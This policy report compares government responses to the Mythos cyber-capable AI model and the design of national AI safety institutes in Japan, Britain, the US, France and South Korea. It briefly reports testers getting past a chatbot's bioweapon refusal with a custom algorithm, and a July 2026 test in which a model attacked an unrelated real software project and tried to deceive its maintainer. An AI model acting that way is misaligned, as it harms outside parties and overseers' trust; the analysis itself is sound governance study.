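Japan's Financial Services Agency, which supervises the country's banks, was the first office to call a meeting. Katayama Satsuki, the finance minister, who is also responsible for the agency, explained why in its *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She said the financial system is so interconnected that an attack could quickly affect markets and undermine confidence. The agency could also call in the banks it supervises without waiting for another ministry. Katayama said the banks welcomed the meeting because no bank could work out the threat alone.

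The AI Strategic Headquarters also had an early opportunity to respond. Its expert panel, which includes the head of Japan's AI safety institute, met on 9 April, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). But the panel had only two days to prepare, and other offices did the urgent work.

Prime Minister Takaichi gave her instruction at an informal cabinet meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. By then the financial regulator and the economy ministry had both started to respond. The centre had also been somewhat involved, since the National Cybersecurity Office had sent someone to the bankers' meeting in April.

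The centre's influence is easier to see in the ministries that acted later. The internal affairs ministry held its meeting three days after the government adopted the package, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*. A week after that, the transport ministry (国土交通省) advised its operators and attached a summary of the package. These ministries might have acted anyway, but the timing suggests that the centre at least got them to act sooner, a mild form of steering that met no visible resistance.

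### Project YATA-Shield

The package came out of the first joint meeting of ministries and agencies on the subject. Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* lists senior officials from the National Cybersecurity Office, the police, the financial regulator, the Digital Agency and the defence ministry among those present. The package's name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's imperial treasures.

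A set of slides by the health ministry (厚生労働省), *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, sets out nine measures. Five concern finding and repairing flaws:

- closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies
- an alert to software makers
- technical support from the AI safety institute
- development of new technology
- use of advanced AI in cyber defence

The other four concern the organisations at risk. They are alerts to operators of essential services, early work in finance for other industries to copy, help with training, and action on the government's own systems.

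The alerts asked senior managers to take charge, keep track of their equipment, install software patches faster and prepare to recover from an attack. They asked software makers to remove more flaws before release and supply patches sooner. Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the slides credit British advice on the basics and American advice on isolating and restoring systems. The package's lack of new ideas is not a serious fault, since Sakamoto concluded that nobody had found a decisive defence and that companies had to do the usual things faster and more thoroughly.

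A bigger problem is that the alert nine offices jointly issued to operators contains only requests, much like the alerts that English hospitals received before WannaCry. The government has more control over its own ministries because the National Cybersecurity Office audits them.

The package covers 15 industries, including medicine, so its warnings reach hospitals. The 2025 duty to report attacks did not cover hospitals when the Diet passed it.

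The list of nine offices also shows who was in charge. The National Cybersecurity Office came first, and the Cabinet Office signed through its economic security staff, who are separate from the office that serves the AI Strategic Headquarters. Officials sensibly treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem, and Japan had a body to handle such problems.

Anthropic took the first step in giving Japanese defenders a new tool. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that in early June the company extended Mythos access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Japan's government and several of its financial firms. The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to repair software. The government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access. Taira Masaaki, by then a former digital minister,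 urged the government to consider extending the technology's protection to other essential services.

### Britain, the United States and South Korea

The British government acted within about a week, largely because it already had the model. Anthropic had given early access to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had run the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could measure how much better this one performed.

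The institute published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, and that it succeeded almost three quarters of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

Two days later the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister drew on these tests to warn business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, then wrote to operators of essential services. In that letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black promised to contact them to review progress. A company can easily ignore an open letter from ministers, but the promised review makes Ofcom's letter harder to ignore.

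Britain took eight days to issue a general warning based on its own tests, while Japan took 41 days and relied partly on other countries' advice. Anthropic's choice of early testers explains much of the difference. But the British institute was a useful choice because it had nearly three years of comparable results and staff who could run the tests immediately.

In the United States, large technology companies had the model from the start, which helped protect software that other countries also use. The Treasury led the US government's talks with Japan. Katayama said in April that the United States, which was chairing the G20, was very eager to address the issue. According to the Financial Services Agency, she told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May that allies should respond together, and he agreed. American officials may have first acted on Mythos at home long before these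 talks.

South Korea's science ministry presented a draft security plan for private companies on 29 May, day 52, at a meeting of ministers responsible for science and technology (Digital Today's *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats*). This was 11 days after Japan's package and four days before Anthropic widened access. As in Japan, a ministry with its own responsibilities took the initiative, though it announced the plan at a ministers' meeting.

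Britain's AI Security Institute and Japan's financial regulator both moved early. The institute had access to the model, and the regulator supervised the financial industry. Neither had to persuade another ministry before it started.

This evidence is not enough to rank the four governments' arrangements. Anthropic had found the danger, announced it and restricted the model, so governments did not have to detect anything. They would need quite different abilities to deal with a model that was dangerous in a way its maker had not noticed. Governments also already had agencies and lists of people to warn about hacking, and Japan had reorganised its cybersecurity centre only nine months earlier. The speed of the warnings does not show how many flaws anyone repaired. Even a count of later attacks would be hard to interpret, because it depends on who gets hold of such models and what they do with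 them.

### From a revised plan to a bill

After the alerts, Japan's government turned to its AI plan and AI law. In its June draft, the Cabinet Office warned that AI agents might find weaknesses in a system, put together an attack and revise it on their own. It proposed reviewing the AI Promotion Act and strengthening the staff office of the AI Strategic Headquarters.

The government had Mythos in mind when it wrote this, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. But Mythos prompted only part of the revision, which also dealt with copyright, employment and people's dependence on AI. The draft's main aim was still to get more of the country using AI.

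According to the Kantei, the headquarters approved the draft three weeks later, and Takaichi gave the need to evaluate highly capable AI as a reason for the review. But the working group that was to carry out the review did not meet until 28 October, 110 days later. The outline of a bill was ready only 30 days after that first meeting, so most of the time passed before the work began. The September cabinet reshuffle, which changed the AI minister, probably caused some of the delay.

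Japan moved more slowly after the pension data breach of 2015, when the Diet did not extend central monitoring to the Pension Service until the following year. An outline in under eight months is fairly quick for a law that creates new duties. But it came after the six months that Anthropic's chief executive had given defenders, and the Diet has not yet voted on anything.

### What the bill would change

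The AI Promotion Act gives the state little power over AI companies. Under Article 16, the state can collect information, analyse cases where someone's rights or interests were harmed, and respond with guidance, advice and similar measures. Article 7 calls on companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy, but neither article carries a penalty.

The working group has seven members, mostly legal scholars and practising lawyers. At its first session, members said that voluntary information-gathering had worked in some cases and failed in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They also asked whether the state could demand a report when harm was only likely, since Article 16 assumes that harm has already happened. The question matters for a model like Mythos, which alarmed governments before anyone in Japan had reported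 damage from it.

In a later article, 日本時事新聞 describes the outline of 18 November, which admitted that some companies had not cooperated with an investigation under Article 16. It did not name them. The outline proposed the following changes:

| Subject | Present law | Outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No specific duty on providers | Providers of the most capable AI must take safety measures |
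| Information | The state can investigate, but companies can decline to help | Providers must report serious harm and answer the state's demands for reports |
| Inadequate measures | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
| Refusal | No penalty | Penalties |
| AI safety institute | Not part of the act's powers over companies | A larger role, written into law |

The duties would cover only cyberattacks, unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else. A company that builds another firm's AI into its own product would generally not have these duties, because the outline places them on the original provider.

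The outline calls its penalties "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would not face punishment for the neglect itself. The state would first have to ask for a report or tell the provider what to do, and the provider would have to refuse. (The outline is not quite consistent on this point. Its list attaches penalties to reports and orders, while its explanation also mentions ignoring a recommendation.)

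This approach lets the government act without defining in advance exactly what counts as safe, and it gives a cooperative company the chance to fix a problem. But moving from a request to a recommendation to an order takes time, and a dangerous model could do damage in the meantime. Members of the working group had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties at their first session. The outline rejected direct penalties.

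The companies that gave evidence on 11 November disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported government supervision of only the most advanced developers, with reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google opposed any duty before a model's release and wanted incident reports mainly for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. If the state could learn of dangers only through reports on such cases, it would have received none about Mythos in April. The outline avoids this by letting the state demand information when serious harm is merely likely.

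The outline of the bill presented on 27 November keeps a requirement that providers of advanced AI take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The government wants to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet soon, but until it passes, officials can only issue guidance and advice. In April, Katayama had doubted whether restricting such models was possible.

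### Foreign companies and thresholds

The companies that prompted the bill are American, so its effect depends heavily on whether Japan can enforce it abroad. Members of the working group warned that a law foreign firms could ignore would burden only Japanese ones. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, made the same point at the hearing. In response, the November outline states that foreign services should "naturally" fall under the law if people in Japan use them to a certain extent, but it does not settle how to enforce the law against them.

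Enforcement should be easier against companies with offices and customers to lose in Japan, such as the three foreign firms at the hearing. It would be much harder against an unknown developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The working group listed this case among its problems. On 9 November, Takaichi told a meeting hosted by the French government that cooperation is essential because the effects of advanced AI cross borders (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)).

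The group also has to decide which models are capable enough for the duties to apply. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train it. California's law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. With a fixed threshold, companies know in advance whether the law applies to them. Some members feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell.

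But members also expected the amount of computation needed to fall, and suggested measuring what models can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. In about 3.3 years, a model as capable as one that only just crosses California's threshold today would fall below the EU's lower threshold. A threshold based on ability would not go out of date in this way, but somebody has to run the tests, and a company might not know whether the law covers its model until they are finished.

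The weakest point of the November outline may be its condition about use in Japan. In April 2026 only about 50 organisations had Mythos, and Japan's government and banks had to wait until June. Hardly anyone in Japan could have been using it when the alarm began, so the outline might not have covered the model that prompted the bill. An attacker abroad could also use a model against a Japanese hospital even if it were not on sale in Japan.

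## Where AI safety institutes sit and what they can do

A law that applies only to AI models above a certain level of ability requires someone to measure it. Several governments have given that job to an AI safety institute. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan opened its own in February 2024. By April 2026, the British institute could measure the abilities of a dangerous new model within days, while the Japanese one mostly wrote guides for companies. These two institutes sit in different parts of government, but that may not explain the difference in what they can do.

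### What an institute needs

Finding out what a model can do takes skilled staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts at the UK institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm. Testers who could not write one might have concluded from the refusal that the model was safe.

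Testing also takes computing power because testers must run each task many times. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts have less than a 10% chance of revealing the ability, and testers need about 300 for a 95% chance. Each attempt at a long hacking task can take hours. An attacker with enough money can keep trying, so an institute that can run only ten attempts will usually underestimate the danger.

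Access to a model before its release gives the company time to fix problems and the government time to warn those at risk. Testers also need a version with some safeguards switched off, because with only the public version they may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it.

Any institute can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government without any access agreements can therefore test dangerous abilities on its own computers, but only several months after they appear in leading closed models.

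Some results are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method for breaking into hospital software that nobody has fixed yet, so an institute needs isolated computers, vetted staff and a settled rule about whom to tell first. It also needs a particular official who receives its findings and can act on them.

### Five institutes compared

The table gives the most recent figures available for late 2026, although some are older. The American figures are especially uncertain, because one Japanese government paper lists about 30 staff, based on information from 2024, and another lists about 60.

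| | Japan | UK | United States | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA, a public technology agency | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology | None; a network of existing bodies | ETRI, a public research institute |
| Reporting line | Cabinet Office leads on policy; economy ministry and Digital Agency oversee the host | Technology secretary | Commerce Department on paper, but staff report to the White House | Prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Science ministry |
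| Staff | About 30 in March 2026 | Over 200 | About 30 to 60 | Mostly the members' own | About 30 planned at the start |
| Budget | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplement), then ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplement) | About £66 million a year | $10 million in fiscal 2024 | Mostly the members' own | Through ETRI |
| Model access | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic | Early access by agreement with leading companies | Testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Voluntary | Voluntary, partly through a consortium with Korean companies |
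| Legal powers | None | None | None | None; the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models | None; the science minister enforces the AI law |

None of the five institutes can make a company hand over a model, so differences in legal powers cannot explain why the British institute has had more access than the others.

### Japan's institute and its many partners

The secretariat of Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is inside the IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency (J-AISI, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with five research and technology bodies, including the IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, while a steering committee chaired by the institute's executive director assesses its projects. The executive director, Murakami Akiko, is also group chief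 data officer of the insurer Sompo.

The Cabinet Office thus sets the direction for people who work for other organisations. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for managing information, and finds that its many layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. The different information rules are a particular problem when a tester finds something dangerous, because the tester has to work out which partners may see the result before warning any of them.

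In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams. It struggled to recruit, partly because of limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. By July its organisation chart had only three teams, one of them for evaluation and research.

So far J-AISI has mainly produced guides on what to check in an AI system, how to attack one's own system to find weaknesses, how to manage data and how to respond when an AI system fails. It has also run joint tests with foreign institutes and published a free evaluation tool, which it discussed with about ten companies. This work can help a hospital supplier that wants to put AI into a product, but it is much less useful to a minister who needs to know within days what a new frontier model can do.

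In October 2025 J-AISI signed an agreement with Anthropic to share information, develop tests and exchange views. The Japanese government's summary of the agreement does not mention testing models before release, and Japan had to wait until June 2026 for access to Mythos.

The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) is unusually critical of the government's own institute. It concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Japan's public research bodies knew a good deal about AI safety, but J-AISI had not come to coordinate their work and merely used their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a set of test data that J-AISI gave to other countries under its own name. Contractors including the electronics company NEC made a tool that J-AISI published, probably the same one that J-AISI's report presents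 as its own work. J-AISI did not check models for hidden "back doors" or for attempts to influence users' political views.

The economy ministry (経済産業省) similarly concluded in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) that weak staffing and funding had left the institute without adequate safety and security functions. Both offices were arguing for more money, so they had a reason to stress the failings. But they were also criticising arrangements for which they were partly responsible, and the institute's own report supports much of what they wrote.

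### The promise of 200 people

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters to aim for a staff of 200 at the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), similar in size to Britain's institute. She told the AI minister and the economy minister to gather staff from every ministry and from companies and universities. The same day, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed pay above civil service levels, stable annual funding and a formal role for the Cabinet Office in running the institute. It also wanted AI companies around the world to ask J-AISI to test their models before release.

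The Cabinet Office scaled this back to a target of 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number the prime minister had asked for. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplement. At the paper's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound, the ¥8.8 billion is about two-thirds of what the British institute spends in a year.

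J-AISI has much more money but few staff, so it will probably have to pay other organisations to do much of the work. The budget already includes robot safety research by a public research institute. Contracting out can be sensible, but an institute needs its own experts to judge the results, as the Digital Agency and its predecessors learned with computer systems. The money also came from a supplementary budget, which is a poor basis for offering permanent jobs.

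Some of the new staff were to come from the ministries. From mid-February the Cabinet Office asked them to lend 13 officials for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026:

| Work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for health care, robots, finance and other fields, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Planning, accounts, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
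| Contact with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people develop and use AI | 1 |

The plan was to hire mostly researchers and engineers for the other new posts. The officials on loan could help J-AISI deal with their home ministries, but they would help less with testing, because only three of the 13 jobs concern security.

The paper is dated 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Under its timetable, J-AISI would spend the first year building a place to test models and run evaluations later, including tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The government had identified what it lacked four months before the alarm, too late to do much about it.

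### Connecting test results to ministries

In July 2026, Takaichi promised to strengthen J-AISI and said the government would use outside technical specialists, according to the Kantei. The second AI basic plan by Japan's Cabinet Office tasks the institute with evaluating frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". The results would feed into the plan's promised mechanism for connecting tests to ministries' rules.

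J-AISI already has some of the channels it would need. The health ministry and the National Cybersecurity Office both sit on its council, and the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to give technical help with state investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. But a ministry can receive a test result at a meeting and do nothing about it. *Post Election Japan*, a law firm note published on JD Supra, points out that J-AISI is not a regulator and does not issue fines or approvals.

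A simple mechanism could work. When testers find a serious danger, they would report it to a designated official in each affected ministry, who would have to reply within a few days, saying what the ministry intends to do. The Cabinet Office would see both the warning and the reply. This would prevent a repeat of 2015, when officials each assumed that someone else had passed on the warning, though the health ministry could still disagree with the testers.

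The planned revision of the AI Promotion Act could give the results more force. If the state gains the power to order a company to take safety measures, it will need evidence that the company's existing measures are inadequate, and J-AISI is the obvious body to provide it. According to 日本時事新聞, a larger role for J-AISI was missing from the first proposal of 11 November but appeared in the outline a week later. The outline left open how large that role would be.

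### From taskforce to ministry in the UK

The UK comes closest to a test of whether an institute's position in government matters, because much the same organisation first had direct access to the prime minister and then became an ordinary part of a ministry. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with an initial £100 million. In June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting to Sunak and the technology secretary. The taskforce was never purely a prime ministerial body, because its staff belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from the beginning.

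The connection to Sunak helped most with speed. Hogarth, who described the taskforce as a start-up inside government, recruited researchers from universities and AI companies within months. The taskforce's advisers included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who would not normally advise a new team in a small department. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research, a promise that a junior official could hardly have obtained.

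In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the department. It kept Hogarth and most of its freedom to hire. It advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of the usual civil service salary. That was well below what a leading AI company pays, but enough to attract people who wanted to do this work and could not have accepted an ordinary official's salary.

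The promised access took longer. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. By then the institute had been in the department for a year and Sunak had lost an election. His backing had produced the promise, but the companies kept it mainly after he left office, when the institute had enough skilled staff to give them something useful in return.

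Computing power also came mostly in the second stage. Sunak's government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. The institute has priority use of it and other public machines. The British institute had more than 200 staff by April 2026, including 90 specialists, and was aiming for 300, according to Japan's Cabinet Office.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime. The organisation survived both this change and the change of government the year before. Sunak's successor might easily have abolished a taskforce more closely tied to him, as Liz Truss abolished Boris Johnson's science council.

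But the institute kept some of its connection to the centre. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. In September 2026 the British Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also be security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. The department pays for the testing and answers for it in parliament, while someone who understands the tests can take the results to the centre. The arrangement depends heavily on one person, much as Japan's two AI bodies depend on one minister.

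The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the institute also grew and became better known. It might have achieved just as much if it had kept reporting to the prime minister. But moving into a ministry did not stop it from hiring staff, testing AI systems or warning ministers.

The UK AI Security Institute's present difficulty has more to do with its lack of powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill for early access to their models may hesitate to criticise them or to support rules they oppose. Legal powers would reduce that dependence but might make companies less forthcoming about problems they are not obliged to disclose.

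### France and South Korea

France put its institute closest to the prime minister. The government created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025. The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and security, runs it with the economy ministry's directorate for companies. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal body.

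This arrangement clearly helps with secure handling, because the cybersecurity agency already belongs to the SGDSN, has vetted staff and knows whom to warn about an unrepaired flaw. France could also start without hiring hundreds of people. But the members have their own work and budgets, the same difficulty J-AISI describes with its partners. INESIA has not published anything comparable to the British tests of new frontier models. Some of its work may be secret, so this doesn't show that it does little, but being close to the prime minister has not visibly given France a leading testing institute.

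South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The initial plan was for about 30 people in three teams, covering policy, evaluation and research. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute but leaves enforcement to the science minister.

The Korean institute is about as small as the Japanese one but has a simpler reporting line, with one host and one ministry. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026) reports that the two held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, a two-day meeting of 30 researchers and engineers. The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on attacking systems that handle images and sound as well as text. Both institutes' records are too short to show whether the simpler reporting line produces better tests.

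### An American institute inside a standards agency

The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The agency cannot punish companies, so they can share information with it more easily. It has also long published careful technical work. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. The institute later published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

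In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. It has had trouble keeping a leader since. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026). In September Paul Christiano, who had led its work on testing models for national security risks, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee (AI포스트, 2026). Governments and the companies they test both need people with Christiano's experience.

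By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, although the centre's formal place in government had not changed, and this raised concerns about their independence. A president can apparently take over a small team in a standards agency without a new law, so placing testers there protects them from politics only if political leaders respect their independence.

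Reporting to the White House might help urgent findings reach decision-makers. It also makes it easier for political staff to hold back inconvenient results, and once the centre stops publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether findings are being passed on or withheld. British practice suggests that an institute can work closely with ministers and still publish much of what it finds, including research of no immediate use to them, such as a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

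### The July 2026 test

An institute that can test dangerous models can also cause harm. In July 2026 the British institute was testing an Anthropic model's hacking ability, with some safeguards off and access to the internet. The model acted against a real, unrelated software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct seriously dishonest.

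The institute deserves credit for publishing an account that embarrassed it. But both accounts came from organisations with a stake in the conclusions. The institute had designed the test and allowed the internet connection, and Anthropic had trained the model, so each had an understandable reason to pay more attention to the other's part in the failure. Japan's cybersecurity centre was in a similar position after the intrusion into its email.

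The British institute answers to the technology secretary, and parliament can question both. These are useful checks on spending and honesty, but few politicians or auditors can judge whether a test environment is properly isolated. Aviation and nuclear power have specialist investigators for a similar reason. An AI institute could have an outside expert approve any test in which a model can reach other people's systems, and a separate body investigate if something goes wrong. Approval would take time, so it makes sense to require it only for those tests.

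The incident matters for Japan because J-AISI is only now building the place where it will test frontier models. Several organisations will share the work, and in an emergency each could believe that another had the authority to stop a test. The proposed changes to the AI Promotion Act would require companies that provide advanced AI to report serious harm, but they would not cover a public institute running a test, because it is not a provider. The government could close this gap with an internal rule before the first dangerous test, without waiting for the Diet.

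### Location, money and talent

The British and Japanese institutes both had a prime minister's backing at the start. Sunak created the taskforce, and Kishida ordered J-AISI's creation in December 2023, two months before it opened. The British institute began with £100 million and could pay specialists more. J-AISI had people on loan from other organisations and could not offer competitive pay. Two years later it still had about 30 staff, and a second prime minister had to order its expansion. Money and hiring rules explain this difference better than distance from the prime minister does.

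Having AI companies nearby also helps an institute recruit. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so their researchers can join the British institute without moving to another city. Several of its staff came from OpenAI and Google. Tokyo has fewer people who have trained or tested a frontier model, and J-AISI cannot quickly change that. But a large pool of talent is of little use to an institute that has too few posts or cannot keep good people. The United States has far more AI companies than Britain, yet its institute is smaller and has lost its leaders.

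Location does matter for some of the five needs. A security secretariat like France's is a good place to keep secrets, and a team close to the head of government can get a company's chief executive on the phone, though neither advantage produces test results. An institute's host matters most when it decides whom the institute can hire and what it can pay, and J-AISI's place inside the IPA may be a handicap in this respect. The Cabinet Office wants to share responsibility for the institute, which requires a change in the law, but a third supervising ministry would complicate the structure unless one of the others gave up some of its responsibility.

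Japan will soon provide better evidence on whether funding or structure has limited its AI safety institute, J-AISI, because it has increased the funding much faster than it has changed the structure. If J-AISI reaches 60 staff by March 2027 and can test a new frontier model itself, a lack of money was probably the main problem. If most of the ¥8.8 billion goes to contractors while specialist posts stay empty, the pay rules and the many layers of governance are more likely to have held it back.

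## Options for placing AI safety work in a government

More money and staff would help an institute test what a model can do, but a government also needs someone to set and enforce rules for developers, lead the response when a model causes harm, and settle disagreements between ministries. It can assign all of this work to one body or divide it among several.

### Four functions and what they need

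Technical evaluation needs specialists, computing power, early access to models and the freedom to report unwelcome results. Rule-making and enforcement need powers from parliament and decisions careful enough to survive a court challenge. Incident command, or control of the emergency response, needs staff on duty and a leader whom ministries will follow. Settling disputes between ministries needs authority over ministers, which in most governments only the head of government or the cabinet has.

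These needs conflict. Testers and enforcers do better at some distance from politicians, who may have praised a company or promised its investment to voters, but settling a dispute between two ministers requires working closely with them. The table gives a rough judgement of how well four placements suit each function.

| Function | Head of government's office | Line ministry | Independent regulator | Divided, with a small central unit |
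|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Quick access to leaders, but political pressure on results | Good if it can pay specialists | Results well protected, but slow to build | Stays with a specialist institute |
| Rules and enforcement | Weak without a statute | Strong, unless the ministry also promotes the industry | Strong | Goes to a ministry or regulator |
| Incident command | Strong | Strong only in its own field | Strong only in its own field | Central unit gets a lead ministry appointed |
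| Disputes between ministries | Strong | Weak | Weak | Central unit prepares the case and the prime minister settles it |

### Nuclear safety in Japan before 2011

Japan has already tried making one ministry responsible for both promoting a dangerous technology and keeping it safe. The January 2001 reforms that strengthened the prime minister also created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside METI, the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. A small expert body in the Cabinet Office, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was responsible for checking NISA's work.

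On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The National Diet of Japan appointed investigators, who interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and found that the regulators and TEPCO had missed many chances to prevent it.

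Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, and the Fukushima plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, but gave it no specific instructions. It left earthquake reinforcement up to TEPCO, and by the time of the accident the company had done none of the required work on the three reactors that melted down. NISA told power companies that they didn't need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. It also failed to pass on safety measures that the United States had ordered after the attacks of September 2001. The investigators thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

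The investigators thought NISA's place in METI had made matters worse, but they gave other reasons too. NISA lacked expertise and let the companies apply rules voluntarily. It had also committed itself to the idea that the plants were safe, which made it reluctant to write new rules.

The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI and close to the prime minister, yet it went along with the delays. This is evidence that moving NISA out of METI would not have been enough.

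### What independence changed

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both bodies. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. The authority is administratively part of the environment ministry, but the minister cannot tell it how to decide a case. The law also restricts its staff from moving to offices that promote nuclear power, so officials on secondment have less reason than usual to please their home ministry.

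The authority has used this freedom to make decisions that NISA probably would not have made. Its stricter standards of July 2013 applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, so companies had to pay for upgrades that NISA had left to their discretion. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for backup facilities against terrorist attacks, and the following year a power company had to shut down a reactor that missed it. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga plant.

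The independent authority was also slow. It opened 18 months after the accident and took another ten months to bring its standards into force. The first reactor to restart under them, at Sendai, took two years from application to operation. The Tsuruga review took nine years, partly because the company had altered geological records. By the end of 2025, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted, and the country had burned a lot of imported gas and coal in the meantime. The authority was only partly responsible, since court cases, local opposition and the cost of upgrades also kept reactors closed.

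The loss of cooperation is harder to measure. The authority kept its distance from METI and the power companies, which helped its reputation but gave it fewer chances to learn from their engineers. In 2016 an International Atomic Energy Agency review team praised its independence but wanted better inspections and more skilled staff. Responsibility for evacuation is also divided between organisations. The authority writes guidelines but does not approve local plans, so a reactor can pass its safety review without the regulator judging whether nearby residents could escape. In 2021 a court blocked the restart of the Tokai No. 2 plant for this reason.

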